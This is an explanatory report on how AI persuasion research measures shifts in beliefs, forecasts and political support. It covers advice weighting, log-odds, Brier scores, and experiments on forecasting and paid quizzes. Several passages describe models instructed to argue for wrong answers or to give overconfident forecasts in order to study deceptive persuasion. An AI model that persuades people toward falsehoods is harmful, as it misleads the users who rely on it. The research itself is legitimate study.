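# How Much Conversational AI Shifts People's Probability Judgments and Beliefs

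## How a change of belief is measured

Research on AI persuasion examines how much a conversation with a large language model changes what a person believes, supports or does. Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to write fluent replies, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them. Experiments on these conversations multiplied after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Researchers have had models advise people on forecasts, argue for right and wrong quiz answers, dispute conspiracy theories and campaign for policies.

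Research on how conversational AI changes beliefs draws on psychologists' older work on how people use advice and political scientists' older work on how messages change opinions. The two fields use different questions and units, so one team reports that people moved 12 points, another that they moved 0.4 standard deviations, and a third that they moved halfway to the adviser's estimate. Comparing these results requires knowing what the participants rated and how the researchers calculated the change from those ratings.

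### Four things a study can record

A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, stated as a probability or on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants look at photographs of people and give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the person was over 21 at the time. The researchers can check every answer against whether the person was in fact over 21. In *Just the Facts*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), participants rate how confident they are that a statement about a conspiracy theory is true, using a slider from 0 ("Definitely false") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely true").

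Confidence in a chosen answer differs slightly from the probability someone assigns to a particular answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants pick one of two predictions, then rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. A 5 on that scale doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Even confidence given as a percentage can hide a change of mind. Suppose someone is 80% sure of answer A, talks to a chatbot, and ends up 60% sure of answer B. Their confidence has dropped by 20 points, but their credence in A has fallen from 80% to 40%. Someone who goes from 70% sure of A to 70% sure of B shows no change in confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) avoids this problem by using a single slider, with one answer at each end and "uncertain" at the midpoint, so one mark records both the choice and the confidence.

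Most political studies use an agreement rating, which records how much a person endorses a statement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) asked UK adults how much they agreed with statements of political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and reported the changes in "percentage points". *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" about propositions such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role", and called the answer a belief.

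A rating of agreement with a policy measures support, and it is hard to say what a 62% probability of a policy statement would mean. Suppose a person's agreement with "The government should raise the tax on petrol" moves from 50 to 62 out of 100. No later event will show whether 62 was too high. The number might stand for mild support held with complete certainty, or for strong support held with doubts. Probabilities also obey rules that agreement ratings do not. The probabilities a person gives to a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, but a person can without contradiction give 60 to raising the petrol tax and 55 to leaving it alone, if both have their attractions. The rating can also rise without any change in factual beliefs, because the person has come to care more about clean air. A 12-point rise in agreement is a real change in support, but the formulas for probabilities later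 in this report do not apply to it.

The last kind of outcome is behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of their two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. With so few data points, a moderate link can't be ruled out, but these results don't justify inferring a change in behaviour from a change in attitude.

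"Percentage point" thus has three meanings in this literature: a change in the probability someone assigns to a claim, a change in position on an agreement scale, and one more person in every hundred who does something. Some studies measure none of these and instead ask people how convincing they found a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of study designs, treats the difference between these opinions and measured change as critical.

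### Rate, converse, rate again

In the standard experiment, participants rate a statement, and researchers randomly assign each of them to a persuasive conversation or a control group. Afterward, all participants rate the same statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups.

Researchers take the first rating mainly for precision. People differ from one another far more than a ten-minute chat changes any of them, and a starting value for each person removes most of that variation. The risk is that people who have just given a number will stick to it. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs across six studies and found about the same effects with and without repeated measurement. In *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler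 reran six classic political science experiments on 13,163 US adults and found that asking twice shrank the effects slightly but consistently. They still recommend asking twice for many purposes. If anything, then, the design slightly understates persuasion.

A first and a second rating are not enough to measure persuasion, because ratings also change without it. One cause is regression to the mean. Every rating contains some noise, from a passing mood or a careless slide of the mouse, for example. If a researcher selects people for their high ratings, noise will have raised many of those ratings, and the second ratings will tend to be lower. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) reports the same effect in low scores, using an untreated control group. The 34 people with low physical-health scores averaged 36.7 on a 0 to 100 scale at first and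 44.9 three months later, a rise of about 8 points without any programme.

For normally distributed scores there is a formula for the expected drift:

expected drift = C × σ × (1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the first ratings, ρ is the correlation between first and second ratings, and C is the number of standard deviations between the selected group's average and everyone's average. The drift is larger when the ratings are less reliable and the selection is more extreme. But Linden's scores were skewed, and the formula predicted a rise of only 3.4 points. Random assignment is safer than the formula because the drift should be the same in both groups and cancel out.

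Regression to the mean can affect persuasion studies in two ways. Some studies select people by their first rating. Costello and colleagues, for example, keep only people who rate their conspiracy theory at 50 or above. In their second experiment, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed it with the AI and by 1.4 points in a control group, so regression to the mean explains little of the drop. Other studies use the first rating to decide which side the AI takes. In Moore and colleagues' study, the model argues for the proposition if the person starts at 50 or below and against it otherwise. Because of noise, low ratings tend to rise and high ratings to fall when people are asked again, which is the direction the AI is arguing in both cases. Without a control group, some of that movement would be counted as persuasion.

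Being asked questions may also change people. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, start by observing that drinkers in the control groups of alcohol trials commonly cut down too. Questions about drinking may make people drink less, or the heaviest drinkers may simply be closer to the average when measured again. Comparison with a control group that answers the same questions accounts for both effects.

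The choice of control group also matters. The simplest kind receives no message and shows how far attitudes drift on their own. An active control is stricter because its members also chat with an AI, but nobody tries to persuade them on the issue. Costello and colleagues had their control group discuss cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had its control group discuss travel. An active control was particularly useful in that study because half of the topics concerned the rules for AI chatbots, and chatting with one about anything might change a person's views on those rules.

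An active control therefore removes the effects of time, the repeated question and contact with an AI, but only part of the effect of thinking about the issue. Members of the control group think about tax reform when they rate it, but they do not then spend ten minutes on it. People who spent ten minutes only writing down their own thoughts about tax reform might also shift somewhat. To separate the effect of the model's arguments from the effect of thinking, an experiment needs a further group that discusses the same issue with an AI that takes no side, or reflects on it alone.

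An active control also does not deal with demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone whose chatbot has just spent ten minutes attacking a theory can guess this more easily than someone who has been chatting about cats. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), cited in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, varied how much they told survey participants about their aims and found that it made little difference to the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but those were ordinary surveys, and a person may feel more obliged to a courteous conversation partner than to a questionnaire. Outcomes that are harder to fake provide better evidence. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) checks what participants report against YouTube watch histories, donation choices and official records of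 who voted.

Dropouts can also bias the comparison, even when people are randomly assigned. In the second experiment of Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of those in the full conversation left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If those who left were annoyed and unpersuaded, the average among those who remained would overstate the AI's effect. The team therefore assumed that dropouts had not changed their beliefs, and still found that the conversation lowered credences by 12.5 points more than the control chat.

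Some experiments save money by giving each participant several conversations, but earlier conversations can affect responses to later ones. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines this effect, called carryover, in designs where every participant goes through two conditions, half in one order and half in the other. An estimate that pools both periods equals the true effect plus half the difference in average carryover between the two orders. If the true effect were 10 points and the difference were 4, the pooled estimate would be 12. The paper also shows that the usual statistical test for carryover is too weak to determine whether pooling is safe.

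Even a well-run comparison of two ratings doesn't show how people's beliefs changed in between. Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message from the AI. About half of their participants barely changed their ratings, while the rest shifted a good deal early on and then drifted partly back, so an average across all participants describes neither group. To measure how much of a change lasts after the experiment, researchers need a follow-up. They can then compute retention, the share of the immediate effect that is still present. If a conversation moves people 10 points on the day and the difference from the control group is 4 points a month later, retention is 40%.

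### Points and standard deviations

The point shift is the change in a 0 to 100 rating. For one person it is

point shift = (rating after − rating before) × s

where s is +1 if the persuader argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against, so that a positive shift always favours the persuader. For a group there are two common versions. One subtracts the control group's average change from the treated group's; in the conspiracy experiment above that gives 14.6 − 1.4 = 13.2 points. The other ignores the changes and compares the two groups' final ratings, as Hackenburg and colleagues do in their work on political persuasion. With random assignment the groups start out alike on average, so both versions estimate the same quantity. A bare before-and-after change, with nothing subtracted, does not.

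Scales differ, and a shift of one point means more on a seven-point scale than on a hundred-point one. The standardised effect is meant to put them on a common footing:

standardised effect = point shift / standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread, so an effect of 0.5 means that the average person moved by half of the typical spread. The size of the effect therefore depends on which standard deviation is used. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the full conversation lowered credences by 10.9 points. The ratings had a standard deviation of 15.6 before the chat and 24.6 after it, because the study admitted only people whose ratings began in the upper half of the scale, and those ratings could then fall into the lower half. Costello and colleagues divided by the average of the two standard deviations and got 0.54. Dividing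 by the first alone would have given 0.70. In a general population with a standard deviation of 30, the same shift would give 0.36. For their second experiment, they used the standard deviation before treatment, pooled across groups, and the full conversation had an effect of 0.88 relative to the control.

A standardised effect tends to be larger in a study of committed believers than in a study that includes people of all views, even if beliefs changed by the same number of points in both. When two studies use the same 0 to 100 scale, it is safer to compare the change in points.

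### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice use what they call the judge-adviser method. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace it back to research on advice between humans. The participant, or "judge", makes a first estimate, sees the adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The result is a fraction:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

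If a person's first estimate is 40, the advice is 70 and their final estimate is 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5, which means they moved halfway from their first estimate to the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

Researchers need people's first estimates, made before they see the advice, to measure how much the advice changed their beliefs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a person whose final answer is close to the advice may have followed it or may have thought much the same all along. For questions with a few fixed answers, researchers often use the switch fraction, which is the share of cases in which people abandon their first answer for the adviser's.

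The fraction can become very large when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who says 40, hears 42 and settles on 50 has a weight of 5. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight. Studies treat these cases differently. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) keeps weights from -5 to 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, drops cases where the advice is less than five units from the first estimate, then raises any remaining negative weights to 0 and lowers any above 1 to 1. Replacing negative weights with 0 raises the average.

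The result also depends on the method of averaging. When *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* averages the fraction person by person, participants give a weight of 0.38 to a company's AI system. A single regression over all the forecasts, in which rounds with large gaps count for more, puts the weight at 0.65. Both figures describe the experiment correctly, but neither shows whether people compromise. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone goes halfway, or that half of them copy the adviser and half keep their own answer. On the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues set, people left their answer essentially unchanged in roughly half of all cases.

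Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that weight on advice suits chatbots at all. The measure requires a single recommendation given at a clear point, whereas a long chat may contain arguments on both sides, a half-hearted suggestion and several changes of framing. The measure works best when the model gives a number.

### Odds

A 12-point rise in a credence can be a modest change of mind or an enormous one, depending on where it starts. To see this, convert the probability p into odds:

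odds = p / (1 − p)

A credence of 50% is odds of 1, or one to one. A credence of 62% is odds of 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.63. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the credence. Multiplying the odds by a given factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Three moves of 12 percentage points compare as follows.

| Credence before | Credence after | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by | Rise in log-odds |
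|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.010 | 0.149 | about 15 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 62% | 1.00 | 1.63 | about 1.6 | 0.49 |
| 87% | 99% | 6.69 | 99 | about 15 | 2.69 |

The multiplier corresponds to the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. Under this rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A chatbot's arguments need to be only 1.6 times as probable if the claim is true to justify a move from 50% to 62%, but 15 times as probable to justify a move from 1% to 13%. Raising a fringe belief from 1% to 13% is therefore a much larger change than the 12-point shift suggests.

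Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, which many people choose on a slider. Near those ends, they also magnify differences that participants may not intend. For example, a slip from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds. These problems are a good reason to report the change in percentage points as well.

### The Brier score

None of the measures so far depends on who was right. For a question with a checkable answer, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

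Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A person who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. If a chatbot moves that person to 62%, the score improves by 0.106 to (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144 if the event happens, and worsens by 0.134 to 0.62² = 0.384 if it does not.

The squaring gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose a person's true credence is q and they report p. The score they should expect is

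q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is outside their control, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Plain distance from the outcome is not a proper rule because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a true credence of 62% expects a distance of 0.47 if they report it honestly and only 0.38 if they claim to be certain. Researchers who pay for accuracy therefore need to consider the scoring rule. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants more money for confidence in correct answers and less for confidence in wrong ones, which is sensible but brings out true credences only if the payments follow a proper rule.

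A single Brier score is weak evidence of whether advice was good, since events given a well-founded 62% probability still fail to happen 38 times in a hundred. Over many questions, moving from 50% to 62% improves the expected score if such events happen more than 56% of the time, the midpoint between the two credences, and worsens it if they happen less often.

### Large shifts and bad shifts

People should change their beliefs when they see good evidence. A patient who is 90% sure that a drug is safe and then learns of a large trial that found the opposite should become much less sure, and no shift in their belief would be a failure to respond to the evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues apply the same idea to advice in general. They say that appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong, and that people can fail at either.

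Where the answer is known, an experiment can separate the two. Truthful persuasion argues for the correct answer and deceptive persuasion for an incorrect one. The truth advantage is the extra effect, if any, of arguing for what is true:

truth advantage = shift under truthful persuasion − shift under deceptive persuasion

If a model moves people 12 points toward the side it argues for, whether that side is true or false, the truth advantage is zero, and whoever chooses the side decides whether people end up better or worse informed. A study in which the model argues only for the true side, or only for the false one, cannot measure the truth advantage, however large the shift it finds.

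Many questions, including most of politics and nearly all personal advice, have no agreed answer, so a Brier score can't be calculated for someone's view on, for example, a petrol tax. Hewitt and colleagues list what could be wrong with an AI's influence in such cases: it could tilt the political balance, have no connection to the truth, or bypass people's own judgement. They propose comparing the influence with that of a deliberative poll, a process that most people accept as fair. A random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, debate in small groups, question experts from opposing camps and then state their views again.

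Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals from past deliberative polls with six models. The average shifts tended to go in the same direction as in the polls, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed only after the polls. Using the polls as a standard is ingenious, but it relies on readers accepting them as fair, and the team warns that two similar shifts can come about in quite different ways.

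Researchers can also check the arguments instead of the conclusion. For example, they can check whether petrol sales fell in a country that introduced a petrol tax, even though they may have no way to score whether the tax is a good idea. In the political persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they called its claim density, and then assessed how many were accurate. This method can detect false claims, but not a case that uses only true statements and leaves out the opposing evidence.

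## Forecasts and numeric estimates made with a chatbot's advice

Forecasting suits research on advice because the forecaster and the adviser can each give a number, and researchers can later compare both with the outcome. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people make forecasts with a chatbot open beside the questionnaire. The experiment took place on November 21, 2023, so it tested an early generation of models.

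### Six forecasts and three assistants

Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December 2023, more than five weeks away: a US index of transport shares, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean that month, the Bitcoin network's hash rate (how many guesses per second its computers make in competing for new coins), the number of commercial flights operating worldwide, the number of AI papers posted on a preprint site that month, and the price of a dollar in roubles. They could enter any number. Everyone earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100 each. The draw was meant to discourage wild guesses, which can be a good strategy when only the most accurate forecaster wins.

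The team randomly gave each participant one of three assistants. The superforecasting assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, with instructions to work like a superforecaster, one of the few people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. These instructions included starting from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), adjusting for current circumstances, weighing the arguments on both sides and stating its uncertainty. The noisy assistant was the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group got DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, with instructions to give no forecasts. The GPT-4 Turbo assistants had no internet access, and their training data stopped in April 2023. Participants had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the assistant as much as they wanted.

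When the researchers asked both GPT-4 Turbo assistants for forecasts directly, the superforecasting assistant was more accurate than the noisy one on all six questions. The noisy assistant overestimated every quantity, in one case by 471%. Participants could not learn this during the experiment because the events had not happened yet, whereas participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) get feedback on an adviser's early answers.

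Schoenegger and colleagues scored each forecast by its distance from the true value, so lower scores are better. They limited the most extreme 5% of scores at each end, divided the scores by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, and capped the results at three standard deviations. They had planned to limit extreme scores only in the control group, but changed this after finding that outliers could make the groups' averages differ by a factor of up to a thousand.

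| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error, superforecasting group | Error, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Arrivals by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
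| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Across all six questions, the average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the noisy one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was 0.04 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.11), which could be due to chance.

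The question about Bitcoin's hash rate strongly affects these results. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median answer in the noisy group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and therefore closer to the truth. Without this question, the average error was 0.67 in the control group, 0.40 in the superforecasting group (41% lower than control) and 0.47 in the noisy group (29% lower). The superforecasting group's advantage over the noisy group was then statistically significant (p = 0.024).

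The reason for dropping the Bitcoin question is plausible, but the team thought of it only after seeing the data, and with six questions, any one of them can change the result. Participants with either assistant did better than the control group whether or not the question is included. Whether good advice beat bad advice depends on including it.

### Why bad advice could still help

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself may have helped. Discussing numbers and uncertainty with an assistant may get people to think harder about the question, even if the assistant's own estimates are poor.

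A simpler explanation is that the assistants told people roughly how large the answer was. Few people know even roughly how many commercial flights operate on a given day. Someone who would otherwise have been wrong by a factor of ten benefits a lot from a figure that is 46% too high, and the noisy group had the smallest errors of any group on this question. The rouble result also fits this explanation. The current exchange rate was public, so the control group could start from a sensible figure without being given a forecast, and the noisy assistant's users did worse than the control group.

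Schoenegger and colleagues also used each group's median forecast as a crude "wisdom of the crowd" estimate. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, the error of these median forecasts was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the noisy one. So the noisy assistant reduced the average individual's error but nearly doubled the error of the median forecast. This would be expected if it eliminated wild guesses, which barely affect a median, and also pulled sensible guesses toward numbers that were too high, which does shift the median. With the Bitcoin question included, however, the noisy group has the best median, and the team takes no firm position on the effect on crowds.

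The control group's chatbot was both weaker than the assistants and forbidden to forecast, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from a more capable model and how much from hearing any number at all. The 24 to 28% gain is relative to people using that weaker chatbot, because no group worked without one. The team concedes that the experiment does not strictly rule out people doing better alone, though they think this unlikely.

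### Accuracy is not movement

The experiment did not record people's forecasts before they consulted the assistant, so researchers cannot calculate the weight on advice, meaning how far people moved from their initial forecasts toward the assistant's. A gain in accuracy is a poor substitute for that measure.

Advice can influence one person more than another yet improve their accuracy less. Suppose the true number is 100 and the adviser says 146. A person who starts at 54 and adopts the advice moves 92 units, a weight of 1, but their error is 46 both before and after. A person who starts at 300 and moves halfway to the advice ends up at 223, a weight of only 0.5, and their error falls from 200 to 123.

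The study is also silent on credences, since all six answers were quantities. Participants did give a few probabilities, for example that a strong earthquake would occur somewhere before the end of the year, but they gave them before the main task and the researchers used them only to sort people by skill. (More and less skilled forecasters gained about equally from the assistants.)

### Better advisers, uneven users

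The models have changed a great deal since. Schoenegger and Park had found earlier in 2023 that GPT-4 did not significantly beat random guessing in a forecasting tournament. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which becomes less reliable with time. The leading systems also search for news and combine several models, so they differ somewhat from an ordinary chatbot. Still, most people would now forecast more accurately if they moved most of the way to the forecast of a system this good.

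It is less clear whether people do so. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot using live questions about economics, business and international relations from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. Participants worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, and each person entered their own probabilities. Ming scored these with the Brier score multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time gives a score of 25.

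The 35 people without AI averaged 14.7 (lower is better), and the models alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the 42 people with AI into three styles after the fact. Nine who reasoned back and forth with the model scored 3.8, and 24 who mostly took its answer scored 10.4. The other nine, who used it to check a guess they had already made, scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Weighted by group size, the average for everyone with AI was about 13.6, barely better than for people working alone.

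These results do not prove that checking a prior guess with a chatbot is harmful. People adopted these styles on their own, and two of the styles have only nine members each. Teammates also influence one another, so there are fewer independent observations than participants. Ming presents the results as preliminary. The scores of the 24 people who supposedly took the model's answer are also puzzling, because anyone who copied even the weakest of the four models should have scored about 7. They may have blended in their own views, or their questions may have drawn worse forecasts from the model. A first forecast from each person would have helped to settle this, but Ming did not collect one either.

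### How far people move toward a number

Weight-on-advice experiments collect a first estimate before participants see any advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 participants played city managers as part of a university course. In a typical round, they read about earlier municipal grant programmes, forecast the number of applications to a new one, saw advice and forecast again. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" like the assistants people use at home, or a human expert. The researchers had set all the advised numbers in advance.

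| Label on the advice | Weight from one regression over all rounds | 95% interval | Weight averaged person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first by one method and last by the other, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Every participant also saw the labels in the same order and paired with the same tasks, so an apparent difference in trust could come from a difference in task difficulty. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that people followed the AI labels more or less than the human one. It does suggest that people moved substantially toward a number whatever its label, covering between a third and two thirds of the distance depending on the method.

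When people saw both AI recommendations together, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. The two AI weights add up to 0.65, the same weight people gave the enterprise AI when they saw it alone. On these figures, adding a second AI opinion mostly reduced the weight people gave the first and didn't change the weight they gave their own forecast, although the tasks differed between rounds with one recommendation and rounds with two.

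This attachment matters when someone tries to steer the result. In some later rounds, the researchers set the enterprise AI's number to miss the truth by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. Anyone who averaged the two recommendations and ignored their own forecast would have been exactly right. Participants missed by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise advice was unadjusted. Within participants, the error was 5.5 lower with the adjustment, with an interval from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the adjustment may not have helped at all.

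In other rounds, people had to type a code within a time limit to get the personal AI's advice. They got it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% with a ten-character code, partly because many who tried ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 people never got it in ten such rounds. A weight of 0.55 applies only to people who see the advice. If a quarter of people see it, and the rest would have responded in the same way, the average weight across everyone is about 0.14. So a small inconvenience can reduce an adviser's total influence more than any plausible change in how much people trust it.

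Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used advice from an actual model. Students read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated what percentage a human had written. They could then revise their estimates after seeing one from GPT-4 or from another participant. They gave more weight to GPT-4 than to their peers. Participants also gave more weight to GPT-4 than to professional linguists in the main experiment, but less in a later one. Fu and Hanaki think that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text may have changed between the two experiments.

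They also separated the decision to use advice at all from how far students moved towards it. Students were more likely to use advice that was further from their own estimate, but when they used it, they moved a smaller fraction of the distance. A single average weight on advice obscures both patterns, and it will differ between experiments just because one used more surprising advice. Relying more on the advice improved accuracy mainly when the advice was good.

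In both of these experiments, the advice is a number given without any argument, and participants cannot ask where it came from. The experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues and by Ming allow conversation but do not collect a forecast beforehand. The weights above are therefore reasonable estimates of how people treat a figure from an AI, but they may be too low or too high for a chatbot that defends its figure at length.

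### Disputed questions that nobody can yet answer

Many worries about AI persuasion concern different questions, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, how much damage climate change will do, or whether two states will go to war. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured people's probability estimates on such a question before and after they discussed it with an AI.

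The lack of direct evidence on how far a chatbot could move someone's probability of an event such as a war is a serious gap. Most people have no stake in the number of commercial flights and will readily accept a better figure, but they may hold firm views on climate change, and the outcome won't be known soon enough to show whether the adviser deserved their trust. Political experiments cover firmly held views but mostly record agreement ratings rather than probabilities. Any estimate therefore has to be extrapolated from experiments on trivia or on policy support, and it isn't obvious which is the better guide, or whether the true figure would lie between them.

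Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confirmation bias* that the method is workable by collecting people's probabilities before and after a chat with GPT-4, but they used questions with known answers. The paid quiz in the next section also includes forecasting questions, but about events that resolved in time to determine participants' earnings.

The closest study on a disputed question used a human persuader rather than a chatbot. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about the probability that AI, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that the danger is extreme, gave the talk, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered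 both before and after the event, the average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among those who had previously heard a little about the topic and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their answer and two lowered it.

The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. Participants also chose among only seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so someone who went from 42% to 58% would count as unmoved. The median rose by 20 points only because it crossed into the next range. The pattern by familiarity is the most useful result because it suggests that an AI's effect might also depend heavily on how much of the argument people have already heard.

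Written arguments seem to shift estimates less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked people for the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after they read a short argument. The average answer rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. The answer format mattered here too. People who used a slider moved more in both directions than those who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, and those with buttons started with lower probabilities. AI Impacts often found the changes hard to tell from random noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness but lowered their probability from 26% to 0%.

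A rise of 1.3 points and the 6-point rise at Harvard may be similar in terms of odds. Going from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and so does going from 5% to 6.3%. For risks that most people consider unlikely, researchers need to report participants' starting estimates and recruit enough people to detect a change of a point or two.

Evidence can also change such probabilities without anyone arguing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw one another's forecasts and the results of a trial on whether language models help people with laboratory work. Most then slightly lowered their probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and their forecasts moved closer together. This is a useful benchmark for how much informed people revise their estimates of a disputed risk when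 given real evidence, but no AI took part in the discussion.

The sources that do involve an AI do not report probabilities. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* examines how a brief session with a popular chatbot affects attitudes toward AI, so it tests exposure to the technology more than any argument about it. The chatbot in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* does argue that AI is dangerous, and afterward it invites users to rate how much it changed their minds. Some users who already agreed answered zero, but some AI safety researchers, who presumably also agreed, gave positive ratings. The developer worries most that the people who respond are not typical of the chatbot's users.

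## A paid quiz with persuaders for right and wrong answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can assign a persuader to argue for a wrong one and count how many people answer incorrectly. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a ten-question quiz with bonuses for accuracy. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer.

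### The questions and the bonuses

The team ran the main experiment on February 10, 2025, with 1,242 US participants and randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders. The other 888 took the quiz, 180 of them alone, 354 while chatting with a human persuader and 354 while chatting with Claude. Every question had two possible answers, and a random draw for each question decided whether the persuader would argue for the correct or the incorrect one, so the same partner could be honest about one question and lie about the next. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

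The trivia questions were true-or-false statements, for example that Ederle was the surname of the first man to swim the English Channel (false, since Gertrude Ederle was the first woman). A second set, which the team calls illusion questions, paired the right answer with an invented one. One asked whether the Incan or the made-up "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The third set asked for forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher in two weeks.

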